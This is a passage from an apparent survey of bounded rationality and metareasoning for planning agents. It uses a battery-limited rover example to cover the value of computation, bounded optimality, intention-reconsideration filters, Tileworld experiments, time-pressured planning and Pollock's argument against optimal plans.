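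It is hard to know where to set the aspiration level. If it is 20, only G1, G2 and G4 together reach it, and they take all ten hours. By the time the rover has found the shared drive, it no longer has enough battery for that set, so it will go on thinking until the battery is empty. It could lower the level as the charge falls, but then it needs a rule for how fast. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers have calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they object that satisficing describes how real decision-makers behave and gives no general method for designing one.

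### What a computation is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard, which he called "type II" rationality: maximising expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a procedure by treating a computation as one more action the agent can take. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out their method. At every moment the agent has a default action, a₀, which is the best it has found so far. It can either carry out a₀ or run a computation d that may lead to a different action, a(d). The value of the computation is

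V(d) = [U(a(d)) − U(a₀)] − TC(|d|)

The bracketed term is the benefit, or how much better the new action is than the default, ignoring time. TC(|d|) is the cost of the time the computation takes. If any computation has a positive value, the agent runs the most valuable one; otherwise it carries out the default action. The agent doesn't know a(d) before running d, so in practice it has to use an expected value, based for example on how much similar computations have helped in the past.

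The rover's default is G2, G3 and G4, worth 17. If thinking took no time, finding the shared drive would let it do G1, G2 and G4 instead, worth 21, so the benefit is 4 points. The hour costs 3 points whether or not the rover finds anything, because it lowers the result from 21 to 18 in one case and from 17 to 14 in the other. If p is the probability of finding a shared drive, the expected value of the hour is

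4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 75%. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the same reasoning gives 3p − 1, so the rover should think if p is above a third. How long an agent ought to deliberate therefore depends on how much its goals are worth, which is one more reason to have weights and not just ranks.

A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, illustrate this with an opinion poll rather than a computation. Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives, and keeping his seat, which he is sure to do, is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat would be worth 300, and running for the Senate and losing would be worth 100. He should run for the Senate if his chance of winning is above 50%. If he now puts it at 40%, a poll is worth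 paying for only if some result could raise that figure above 50%.

Even with a single default action, comparing every possible sequence of computations would take far too long. Russell and Wefald therefore have the agent consider one step at a time and value each step as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop thinking too early. If finding the shared drive took two steps of thinking, and the first step alone never changed the rover's choice, that step would appear to use up time for no benefit, so the rover would never take it.

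Working out V(d) is itself a computation, so there is also a threat of regress. Suppose the rover spent half an hour estimating p to decide whether to pursue G2, G3 and G4 or to think for an hour and then pursue G1 and G2. The remaining 9.5 hours would be too short for either option. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Batali had answered a similar regress by having deliberation end in wired-in responses. Russell and Wefald work out parts of the calculation in advance so that the agent can estimate the value of a computation quickly. Russell and Subramanian consider such methods useful but see no reason to think the approximations are the best available.

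### Choosing the program instead of the action

Russell and Subramanian's own solution is to change what the theory of rationality evaluates. They compare four standards:

| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant | Choosing takes time, so no real agent can do this except in trivial environments |
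| Calculative rationality | Eventually produce the choice that was right when it started thinking | A chess program may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Find the best combination of computation and action for each decision | Finding that combination also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on its machine and in its environment | Somebody has to find that program |

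The first three standards apply to single decisions, while bounded optimality applies to the program that makes all of the agent's decisions. Russell and Subramanian apply it to programs because programs generate both actions and computations and are what a designer can control. This also makes the standard attainable, because the best program is by definition one that the machine can run.

Suppose the rover works for 100 days with the same four jobs each day, weighted 10, 8, 6 and 3. On 40 of those days jobs 1 and 2 share a drive, and the rover can always discover this by thinking for an hour. The designers consider three programs. The third uses a check of the map, which takes almost no time, to pick out 50 days on which the two jobs *might* be close together, including all 40 on which they are.

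| Program | Calculation | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | 17 every day | 17.0 |
| Think for an hour every day | (40 × 18 + 60 × 14) / 100 | 15.6 |
| Think for an hour if the map suggests it | (40 × 18 + 10 × 14 + 50 × 17) / 100 | 17.1 |

The third program is the best of the three, even though on ten of the days it wastes an hour thinking and the rover ends up with 14 points instead of 17. Judged by one of those days alone, the hour looks like a mistake, but the rover could have avoided it only with a better check, which none of the three programs has.

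Russell and Subramanian compare this to the move in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting, though philosophers made that move for other reasons. They also mention Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department might choose its doctoral students. The best procedure for a committee with limited time may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", and they expect the same of the best programs.

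The regress stops because the designers compare the programs before the rover leaves Earth. Their work isn't free, however, and it depends on what they know about the environment. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, write the designer's task as choosing a policy π that maximises

Σ V(π, w) P(w)

where the sum runs over every possible world w that the robot might encounter, V(π, w) is the value of following π in that world, and P(w) is the probability of that world. If P is wrong, the chosen program may be too. Suppose jobs 1 and 2 shared a drive on only 20 of the 50 days that the map picked out. The third program would then average 16.3 points, and the rover would do better never to think at all.

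Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez doubt that designers can prepare a household robot's response to every situation in advance, because there are too many combinations of objects, places and tasks. They accept that reasoning during use is slower than running a prepared response, and suggest that the robot store its solutions to common problems. The robot must then decide when a problem is unusual enough to need fresh reasoning.

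Provably optimal programs exist so far only in simplified settings. Russell and Subramanian construct them for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. For larger systems they define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which resembles judging algorithms by how their running time grows. Some programs meet this standard whatever the time pressure, so designers can use them as components without knowing the exact deadlines in advance.

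### Existing plans as a filter

Bratman and colleagues reduce how much an agent has to think by using its existing plans to limit the options it considers. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and it can ignore any option that would make it late.

In their design, two components generate new options. One looks for ways to carry out incomplete plans, and the other looks for opportunities and threats in the surroundings. A *compatibility filter* then checks whether the agent could carry out each option together with its current plans. The agent deliberates over the options that pass, weighing them against each other, and normally ignores the rest.

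The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. They accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones. A filter that only added up hours would be clogged, because it would stop a rover that had adopted G1 from considering G2 even when the two jobs share a drive.

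Leaving plans incomplete makes unnecessary conflicts less likely. Bratman and colleagues imagine someone who plans to spend all their cash on lunch and also to buy a book. The two plans conflict if the person has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if they have left open how to pay. Details settled far in advance may also turn out to be useless, because the world can change in the meantime.

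An agent that never looked beyond its current plans would miss emergencies and rare opportunities. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option that is incompatible with those plans. Suppose the rover intends G1 and G3, which will use the whole battery, and its camera shows an unusual rock that would take an hour to sample. The filter would normally block this option, but if the operators have listed "a colour not yet seen on this mission" as an override condition, the rover stops to compare sampling the rock with G3, the job it would have to give up. It may still decide to keep G3.

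That makes five possible situations:

| Compatible with current plans | Triggers the override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | The agent considers the option |
| No | Yes | The agent deliberates and changes its plan |
| No | Yes | The agent deliberates and keeps its plan |
| No | No | The agent ignores the option and would have kept its plan anyway |
| No | No | The agent ignores the option but would have changed its plan if it had deliberated |

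In the third row the agent has wasted time deliberating, and in the last it has missed an option it would have preferred. Making the override more sensitive leads to fewer missed options but more wasted time. Even the second row isn't always a success, because the better plan may not be worth what the agent could have done in the time it spent deliberating. For the same reason, the agent in the last row may have been right to ignore the option.

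### Bold and cautious agents

Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the filter, helped build a test environment where researchers could measure how sensitive the override should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid that changes unpredictably while the robot works. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the grid. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way to control deliberation depends largely on the environment.

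In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment in several types of environment. A *bold* agent doesn't reconsider until it has finished its current plan, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They resemble Khan's committed and optimizing agents, respectively.

Schut and Wooldridge repeated this kind of comparison and added a third agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. In their version, holes appear at random on a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent earns ten points for each hole it reaches before the hole disappears. A hole lasts between 240 and 960 time steps, and a new one appears every 60 to 240 steps. The agent always aims for the nearest hole. They varied the *dynamism*, the speed of the world relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from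 0 to 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

The third agent, which they call adaptive, uses a simplified form of Russell and Wefald's method. It continues with its plan if

distance to its current hole < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

and otherwise reconsiders. The number on the right is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole might be. If the average distance is ten squares and two holes have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated, the guess is five. An agent three squares from its hole would keep going, while one that still had eight squares to travel would stop and look for something closer.

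When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better above a dynamism of about 28. The adaptive agent did better than both at every rate of change. The bold agent's advantage in slowly changing worlds is surprising, because the cautious agent lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the general intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when little is likely to change.

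When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent did better, which is true only if moving uses up a limited resource, such as a rover's battery.

The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning became slower. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during longer planning, so the plan is more likely to be out of date and the agent needs to check it sooner.

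These experiments support Pollack and Ringuette's hypothesis, but they leave out much of the rover's problem. Every hole is worth the same, so an agent never has to decide whether to give up an important goal for several lesser ones. Schut and Wooldridge also told the adaptive agent how fast holes appear, and kept that rate constant during each trial. A rover on unfamiliar ground would have to estimate the rate itself, perhaps badly.

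### What may reopen a decision?

The adaptive agent's rule works only in a world where distance to a hole is what matters. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, looks for a rule that would suit an agent with many kinds of goals. He separates the question of when an agent should reopen a decision from the question of how it should revise its other plans if it changes its mind. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington on the same evening. The first question is whether to consider going to the concert at all. The second question, whether to cancel the hotel and sell your ticket to the musical, arises only if you decide to go.

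Cariani argues that an override has to be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide. If it let through only the options that the agent would go on to choose, the agent would have no need to deliberate, so some false alarms are part of the design. If deliberation takes so little computation that the agent can do it all the time, the agent doesn't need a filter. Cariani thinks it is a mistake to assume that faster computers will make every planning problem this easy. His examples are deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and how to finish a half-written script, where there is no fixed list of options to search.

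Cariani considers two approaches and rejects both. One is to reopen a decision when a new prospect is more desirable than what the agent now intends. The other is to treat reconsideration as a form of metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge take this second approach, as do Van Zee and Icard, who have tested several metareasoning strategies in a Tileworld with obstacles. He objects that existing rules, when they are detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. The rule for reaching holes is too specific. A full comparison of desirability would require too much computation, since the agent would have to do most of the work of deliberation to decide whether to deliberate.

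His own proposal is that an agent should reconsider an intention when an incompatible prospect is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. You should reconsider going to the musical if the concert's performer is one of your favourites, which you know immediately, without first working out whether the concert would be better overall, including refunds and train times. The rover's override for rocks of a new colour works the same way.

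This rule takes little computation and doesn't depend on the task. A false alarm wastes only some deliberation, because the agent still compares the options properly before changing its plan. The rule is worse at detecting options whose value is spread across several respects. A rock that was fairly unusual, fairly close and fairly easy to sample might be the best choice overall without standing out in any single respect, so the rover would drive past it. Someone also has to set the threshold for "sufficiently valuable" in each respect. It should presumably be lower in a fast-changing world, as the Tileworld results suggest, and higher when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation.

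Some philosophers have objected to Bratman's theory because they think intentions are only combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani considers this objection unimportant for designing artificial agents. Intentions do a different job from desires in the program because they determine what the agent ignores, and this is reason enough for a designer to store them separately.

### Planning while the clock runs

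An agent that has decided to plan may still have to choose which of several unfinished plans to work on. Most earlier research on planning with durations assumed that the clock starts when the agent begins to act. In 2018, Cashmore and colleagues introduced *situated temporal planning*, in which the clock starts when planning begins. A plan that uses a bus leaving in ten minutes is useless if the planner takes eleven minutes to find it.

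Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, explain how Shperberg and colleagues formalised the resulting choice. The planner has several partial plans, and each will need an uncertain amount of further work and has an uncertain latest starting time. For one partial plan, let m(t) be the probability that completing it takes exactly t units of work, and let D(x) be the probability that its latest starting time has passed by time x. If the planner starts work on it at time b and continues for up to T units, the probability of finishing in time is

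s = Σ m(t) × (1 − D(b + t)), summed over t from 0 to T

The planner tries to divide its effort so that at least one plan is ready in time. Dividing it equally can be the worst policy. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) includes an example in which equal shares are certain to fail. In a simple case of this kind, two partial plans each need four more minutes of work and expire after six. With equal shares, each gets only three minutes before it expires. If the planner works on only one, that plan is ready after four minutes.

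Working on the most promising plan first can also be a mistake. Suppose the rover has these two partial plans, and that success with one is independent of success with the other:

| | Planning time needed | Chance that it works out | Must start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 minutes | 60% | Minute 3 |
| Plan B | 4 minutes | 80% | Minute 7 |

If the rover works on B first, A expires in the meantime, and the chance of success is 80%. If it starts with A and A fails, it still has time for B, so the rover fails only if both plans fail. Starting with A therefore gives a 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92% chance of success. The rover should start with A, the less promising plan, because it expires sooner.

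Finding the best division of effort is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. When the latest starting times are known, a computer can solve the problem faster, but still too slowly for a planner that must make this choice repeatedly during its search. Shperberg and colleagues therefore use an approximate rule. For each partial plan, the planner estimates how much the plan's chance of success per unit of effort would fall if it had to wait for the next round. The planner then works on the plan that would lose most, which is plan A in the example.

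A planner of this kind must still complete a plan before the agent acts. Coles and colleagues drop that requirement, because sometimes the agent can't wait. If a truck is backing towards a self-driving car, the car should move now and work out its route later. A robot with a deadline for dinner can put water on to boil before deciding on the rest of the meal.

Acting early also has a drawback, because it rules out every plan that begins differently. A wrong action may be impossible to undo, whereas a wrong choice about what to think about next wastes only a little computation. Coles and colleagues' planner starts an action only after it has explored a minimum number of continuations, and only if starting the action would raise the estimated chance of success by more than a set margin.

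The rover could benefit from this. Suppose it sets off for job 1 immediately and thinks during the two-hour drive, using hardly any extra battery to do so. It arrives with eight hours left. If it has found that job 2 is on the same ridge, it can do jobs 1, 2 and 4, which take exactly eight hours excluding the drive and are worth 21 points. If not, it can do jobs 1 and 3, worth 16. If p is the probability of a shared drive, the expected value is 16 + 5p, which beats the 17 points for G2, G3 and G4 when p is above 20%. When the rover had to think before it moved, p had to be above 75%.

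Coles and colleagues tested their planner on problems from a robot logistics competition with one, two or three robots, and compared it with the version that has to finish planning before acting. They simulated faster and slower processors by changing how many steps of search the planner could do in a second. With slow processors, the planner that could act early solved many more problems. The difference shrank as the processor became faster, and they note that with a fast enough processor, acting early might give worse results, because the planner could commit to a poor first step when it had time to find a complete plan. On a second set of problems, about office deliveries, nearly every version solved nearly all the problems. Coles and colleagues suggest using the planner on space robots, whose processors are much slower than those on Earth.

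### Learning when to think

An agent can learn from experience when it is worth thinking, instead of calculating the value of each computation. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in five games. In Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris, the game continues while the agent thinks. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while the agent thinks, but each player has limited time on the clock.

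Their agent has three parts. A fast network supplies a move in about two milliseconds. A slower planner uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a better one. A small third network, the gate, sets how long the planner runs, based on the state of the game. In Pac-Man, for example, it chooses between one and four frames, where a frame is one step of the game. If it chooses four, the fast network plays the next three moves while the planner works, and the planner supplies the fourth. The planner takes those three moves into account, so it plans for the situation the agent will be in when the fourth move is played.

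The gate did better than any fixed thinking time and several hand-written rules in all five games. In Pac-Man, Snake and Tetris, all the agents averaged the same amount of search per frame, so the advantage came from choosing when to think longer. The trained gate also worked without changes when the game and the agent ran in real time on separate processors.

Muppidi and colleagues call the regress the "paradox of planning-about-planning", and found that an agent that naively plans how long to plan can become paralysed. The gate avoids this because running it takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes. This is a modern form of Russell and Subramanian's solution, with most of the reasoning about reasoning done during training. It has the same weakness, since the gate learns the value of thinking in one game and may be wrong in another.

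The gate also learns from the game itself how much delay matters, because an agent that thinks too long in Pac-Man gets caught. In *When to Plan* (2026), by contrast, the designer sets the penalty for planning. The agent chooses between a fast policy, trained by imitation on a limited range of situations, and a planner that is reliable everywhere but slower. Each action carries a penalty of one unit, and planning k steps ahead adds αk. If α is 0.5, planning and carrying out four steps adds up to 2 + 4 = 6 units, compared with 4 for four steps under the fast policy. Planning is then worthwhile only if the fast policy would waste more than two units, which is most likely in situations unlike those it was trained on. If the designer sets α too high, the agent will use the fast policy even in situations where it chooses badly.

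Deliberation costs some agents money. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) concerns groups of satellites that take images for paying customers. Each satellite has little computing power, so it misses chances to take pictures while it works out a new schedule, and messages between satellites often cost money too. When circumstances change, each satellite therefore first uses a rule to decide whether to compute a new schedule or keep the old one. The bold and cautious agents in Tileworld face the same choice, but a satellite can use the prices of the images to estimate what it stands to lose.

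In other recent work, robots do more of their thinking while moving, so that it delays them less. *PACE* (2026) has the robot reason about its next steps while it carries out the current ones. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026), a robot that commits to a longer series of movements has more time to compute a better plan for what follows, but is slower to react if something goes wrong during that series.

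In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), a robot that discovers a problem requests a correction from a large pretrained model and meanwhile continues with the parts of its plan that the problem doesn't affect. The request lists the actions still in progress, but the model is not allowed to assume that they will succeed. If one of them fails before the answer arrives, the robot discards the correction and starts again from the new failure.

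## Uncertain outcomes and the case against optimal plans

A robot has to allow for actions that fail, but the rules for ranking sets of goals compare only what the agent would achieve if everything went to plan. Suppose that the rover's drill is worn, so job 1 has a 10% chance of success, while the other three jobs are certain to succeed. The rover finds out whether job 1 has worked only at the end of its six hours. The expected value of a set is the sum of its goals' weights, each multiplied by its chance of success. With weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3:

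| Set | Expected value |
|---|---|
| G1, G3 | 0.1 × 10 + 6 = 7 |
| G2, G3, G4 | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 |

Strict priority still selects G1 and G3, because the rover has a plan for G1 and enough battery to carry it out. The rover gives up two goals it could be sure of achieving for a one-in-ten chance of achieving another.

With these weights, the larger set was one point better even when every job was certain to succeed, so risk explains only part of the gap. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 show the effect of risk more clearly because they match strict priority when outcomes are certain. With a worn drill, the expected score for G1 and G3 falls from 10 points to 2.8, while the other set stays at 7. The rover should then choose G1 and G3 only if job 1's chance of success is above 62.5%. No finite weight for G1 would reproduce strict priority at every level of risk, since a small enough chance of G1 is always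 worth less than G2 and G4 for certain. An agent that follows strict priority has to prefer even a one-in-a-million chance of G1 to the certainty of G2 and G4.

The figure of 62.5% also depends on when the rover learns of a failure. If it could tell after one hour whether the drill would work, it would still have nine hours for G2 and G3, worth 6 points. Trying job 1 first would then be better if the chance of success were above 25%. Under uncertainty, the planner therefore has to consider branching plans, not just lists of jobs.

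One repair is to call a plan feasible only if it is likely enough to succeed, much as AgentSpeak(RT) does with its time estimates. With a threshold of 50%, the rover would rule out G1, go down its list and adopt G2, G3 and G4. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for what the agent would give up by trying a goal. If the battery lasted sixteen hours, the rover could try job 1 without giving up any other goal, but the threshold would make it leave six hours unused. And if G1 had a 51% chance of success, the rover would treat it as certain and give up G2 and G4 for it, even if the goals' weights justified that only at 62.5% or more.

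### What a ranking has to add

*Decision-theoretic planning*, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe it, looks for plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, ask when an agent could ignore utilities and just maximise its chance of reaching the goal. This is safe only if all outcomes that achieve the goal are equally good and all the others are equally bad. An agent with a single all-or-nothing goal may meet this condition, but the rover doesn't, because it can achieve some of its goals without the others.

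The rover needs weights that measure how much more one goal matters than another, and decision theorists derive these from lotteries. The operators could ask themselves what chance of finishing job 1, with nothing finished otherwise, would be as good to them as finishing job 2 for certain. If the answer is 80%, and G1 has a weight of 10, then G2 has a weight of 8. Answers of 60% and 30% for the other two jobs give weights of 6 and 3. Operators who held to strict priority couldn't answer the question, because they would take the gamble at any probability above zero.

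Adding up the weights also assumes that it doesn't matter how the risks are combined. Compare two gambles. In one, the rover has a 50% chance of finishing both job 1 and job 2 and otherwise finishes nothing. In the other, it finishes exactly one of them, with equal chances. Both are worth 9 points, since each job has a 50% chance either way, but operators who would hate to end the day with nothing may prefer the second gamble. They could express this by subtracting, say, four points when the rover achieves both goals:

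value = 10x + 8y − 4xy

where x and y are 1 if the rover achieves G1 and G2 respectively, and 0 if not. The first gamble is now worth 7 and the second still 9. Haddawy and Hanks allow corrections of this kind. Their model requires only that the agent's attitude to risk about one goal doesn't depend on how far it achieves the others.

This requirement concerns the agent's preferences, not what it can achieve. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that should be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road to the depot is muddy. There may be no plan that achieves both, but a clean truck can still be worth the same wherever it is. Similarly, the rover's weights can be independent even though G1 and G2 compete for one battery. Wellman and Doyle draw the related conclusion that, under uncertainty, achieving a goal need not raise an agent's expected utility, because achieving it may make other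 things the agent values less likely.

The probabilities have to be of the right kind too. Suppose that past rovers usually finished job 1 on days when they skipped job 4, but only because their operators tended to skip job 4 in clear weather. Skipping job 4 is a sign of clear weather, but it doesn't clear the sky. The philosopher John Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, uses an example from Robert Stalnaker. A gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. If people judged smoking by how often smokers get cancer, they would give it up for nothing, since they would still have the gene. Pollock therefore starts from the probability of each background condition B before the act A, and works forward to the outcome O:

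causal probability of O = Σ P(B) × P(O given A and B)

### Deadlines and partial success

Haddawy and Hanks build an agent's utility function out of its goals, so that a planner can still use the goals to guide its search. In the simplest version, the utility of everything that happens while the agent carries out a plan is

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ

Each Uᵢ measures how well the agent has satisfied goal i, Uᵣ measures how well it has done on resources such as fuel, and the k's are weights. An all-or-nothing goal scores 0 or 1, but other goals can score in between. For example, if the goal is to have a block on a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might score 0.7.

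A goal's score can also depend on when the agent achieves it. In one of their examples, a truck has to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. Its deadline is 240 minutes away, and deliveries lose value steadily over the next forty minutes, after which they are worthless. A ton that arrives in minute i of those forty scores (41 − i)/82. Haddawy and Hanks compare two plans:

| | Possible results | Expected score |
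|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50%: one ton in minute 1 and one in minute 2; 50%: two tons in minute 1 | 0.970 |
| Plan 2 | 60%: two tons in minute 2; 40%: two tons in minute 1 | 0.961 |

The first plan is slightly better because its tomatoes tend to arrive earlier. A classical planner would have rejected both, since neither delivers four tons.

When goals lose value if they are achieved late, the order of the jobs affects the value of a plan. Suppose that G2 is worth 8 points if the rover achieves it by hour 8, and two points less for each hour after that. G2, G3 and G4 are then worth 17 points in total if the rover does job 2 first, but only 13 if it does job 2 last. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock concludes that an agent has to evaluate a plan together with its schedule, rather than choose the plan first and schedule it afterwards, as most practical planning systems did. He allows the schedule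 to be imprecise, because leaving details open helps an agent avoid conflicts, as Bratman and colleagues also argued.

### When nobody knows the numbers

An obvious objection is that operators often don't have the numbers. Nobody has a record of how often a job succeeds on ground that no rover has crossed, and Haddawy and Hanks themselves call it a daunting task to ask about every lottery over every outcome. A ranking requires much less information. If the operators know nothing about the rover's chances, acting as if every feasible plan will work may be the best they can do.

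The reply is weaker when the operators have a rough idea of the goals' relative importance. At a 10% chance of success, G1 and G3 are the better set only if G1 is worth more than ten times as much as G2 and G4 together. Operators may be sure that G1 isn't worth that much even if they can't say whether it matters 1.2 times or three times as much as G2, and this rough bound on the weights is enough to settle the choice.

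Haddawy and Hanks ruled out 28 of the 41 possible plans in a delivery problem without using the exact utility function. They needed to know only that the decision maker preferred using less fuel, delivering more and delivering earlier, and that these preferences were suitably independent. Choosing among the remaining 13 plans could still require numbers.

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that a real agent can't store a ranking of all the outcomes it might have to evaluate, so it has to assign them numbers instead. He is right that numbers take less room to store, but the agent still needs some way to get them.

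### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

If the numbers are available, it seems natural to tell the agent to find the plan with the highest expected value. Most decision-theoretic planners were built on that idea, and Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that it is a mistake. His argument has four steps:

1. A rational agent has to choose its actions as parts of plans.
2. The plans that a real agent can make are *local*. They serve a few goals and leave the rest of the agent's future open.
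3. An agent can almost always improve a local plan by adding steps that achieve some unrelated goal.
4. Almost every plan therefore has a competitor with a higher expected value, and outside restricted problems no plan is optimal.

If agents should adopt only optimal plans, they should adopt hardly any, which is absurd. Pollock concludes that finding the optimal plan can't be the aim of rational planning.

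### Do actions have to come in plans?

For the first step, Pollock imagines a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once risks damaging the springs. Even so, the overloaded trip may be the most valuable single action, because a trip with only one of the metals delivers half the cargo. Two separate trips would be better, but an agent that compared only single actions would never consider the pair. Actions can also interfere with each other. The best time for a delivery robot to recharge depends on which charging station it will use, so it can't choose the time and the station separately.

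Decision theorists can answer the truck example by valuing the first action according to what the agent will be able to do next. Taking the gold alone then beats the overloaded trip, because its value includes the chance to come back for the silver. So the example doesn't refute choosing one action at a time, as long as the agent looks ahead. But looking ahead to a second trip is planning, whether or not the agent commits to the result. Pollock's first step holds if it means only that an agent can't value an action without considering what else it will do.

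Modeling plans may not require a new theory of choice. van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, ask whether decision theory can adequately account for people's habit of settling plans in advance. In a separate paper, Roy adds plans and intentions to a standard decision-theoretic model instead of replacing it.

### Can an agent always improve a plan by adding to it?

Pollock's main example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 has an expected value of 10, and delivering it to office 2 has an expected value of 9 because office 2 is further away. Of these two plans, the one for office 1 is better. But the robot could also deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery. If recharging is worth 5, that plan is worth 14, which is more than the plan for office 1. Delivering to office 1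 and then recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the plan for office 2 could reverse the ranking again.

Comparing a delivery with a delivery plus a recharge seems unfair, and one could forbid the comparison because the longer plan merges two unrelated plans. Pollock replies that moving the gold and moving the silver are also unrelated plans, so forbidding such mergers would rule out the right answer for the truck.

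Even if we compare only plans that are real alternatives, they don't divide into neat groups from which to pick one. Pollock counts two plans as competitors if merging them gives a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone. By this test, the two deliveries compete, because a second copy adds work and no benefit. But suppose a bride wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed necklace competes with a scarf that is both borrowed and blue, and the scarf competes with a blue ring, but the necklace and the ring don't compete, because together they give her both things she wants.

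If the rover's goals G1 to G4 have weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3 and every job is certain to succeed, the rover can improve on a plan for G1 only until it reaches the plan for G2, G3 and G4. That plan is worth 17 points and uses the whole battery. No feasible plan is worth more, so it is optimal in the ordinary sense.

### Does a fixed horizon restore the optimum?

A finite set of possible plans always includes one that is at least as good as all the rest, but an infinite set may not. Suppose the light on Mars improves a little every day, so that a photograph taken on day n is worth 10 − 1/n points, and there is no penalty for waiting. Each day is better than the one before, so no day is best. If the photograph is due by day 30, day 30 is best. A fixed horizon, meaning a time beyond which the agent ignores the consequences, can therefore restore an optimum.

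However, which plan is optimal depends on the planning horizon. Suppose the rover has ten hours of battery today, but a dust storm will leave it only five tomorrow. If it plans one day ahead, it does G2, G3 and G4 today for 17 points. The remaining goal, G1, takes six hours, so the rover can't do it tomorrow and the total stays at 17. If it plans two days ahead, it does G1 and G3 today and G2 tomorrow, for 24 points. Pollock similarly objects to planners that solve one small problem at a time, because the best solution to a larger problem need not contain the best solution to a part of it.

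A finite plan library has a similar effect. If no plan in the library can call itself as a subgoal, the agent can combine the plans for its current goals in only finitely many ways, so a best combination exists. This is why GROVE can rank every execution, and why the axiom requiring the most beneficial set of intentions makes sense for the four jobs. But the combination is best only among those the library allows. If a planner discovered that jobs 1 and 2 share a drive, the rover could achieve G1, G2 and G4 for 21 points, and the previous best of 17 would no longer be optimal.

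Pollock accepts that optimal plans can exist in "toy problems", where the actions, goals and time are limited in advance. His argument concerns agents such as a rover that explores an unknown planet for years, learns that sand of a certain colour is too soft to drive on, and acquires new goals when it sees a storm coming. For such an agent, the natural way to avoid the extension problem is to compare *universal plans*, which specify what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. A universal plan cannot be extended, so if there is a best one, no other plan is better.

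He objects to universal plans because of their size. An agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than his estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe. This is a good reason not to require real agents to find the best universal plan, but it doesn't show that the best plan is undefined. An agent with a finite life and finitely many possible actions and observations has a best plan, even if nobody could find it.

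Even when a problem is very large, an agent can sometimes prove a plan optimal by a short argument, without searching through the alternatives, as another of Pollock's examples shows. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each removed block earns 100 dollars, and each push costs two. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. The agent gets 300 turns, and between turns it can pay a dollar to see which blocks are left. The first push on a block earns 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars on average. A second push on the same block, without looking, earns only 2.50 and uses up a turn. The best plan is therefore to push each button once and never look, which people tend to work out quickly. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, and Pollock reports that none of the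 planners he surveyed could solve the problem. He uses the example to show that agents don't need universal plans.

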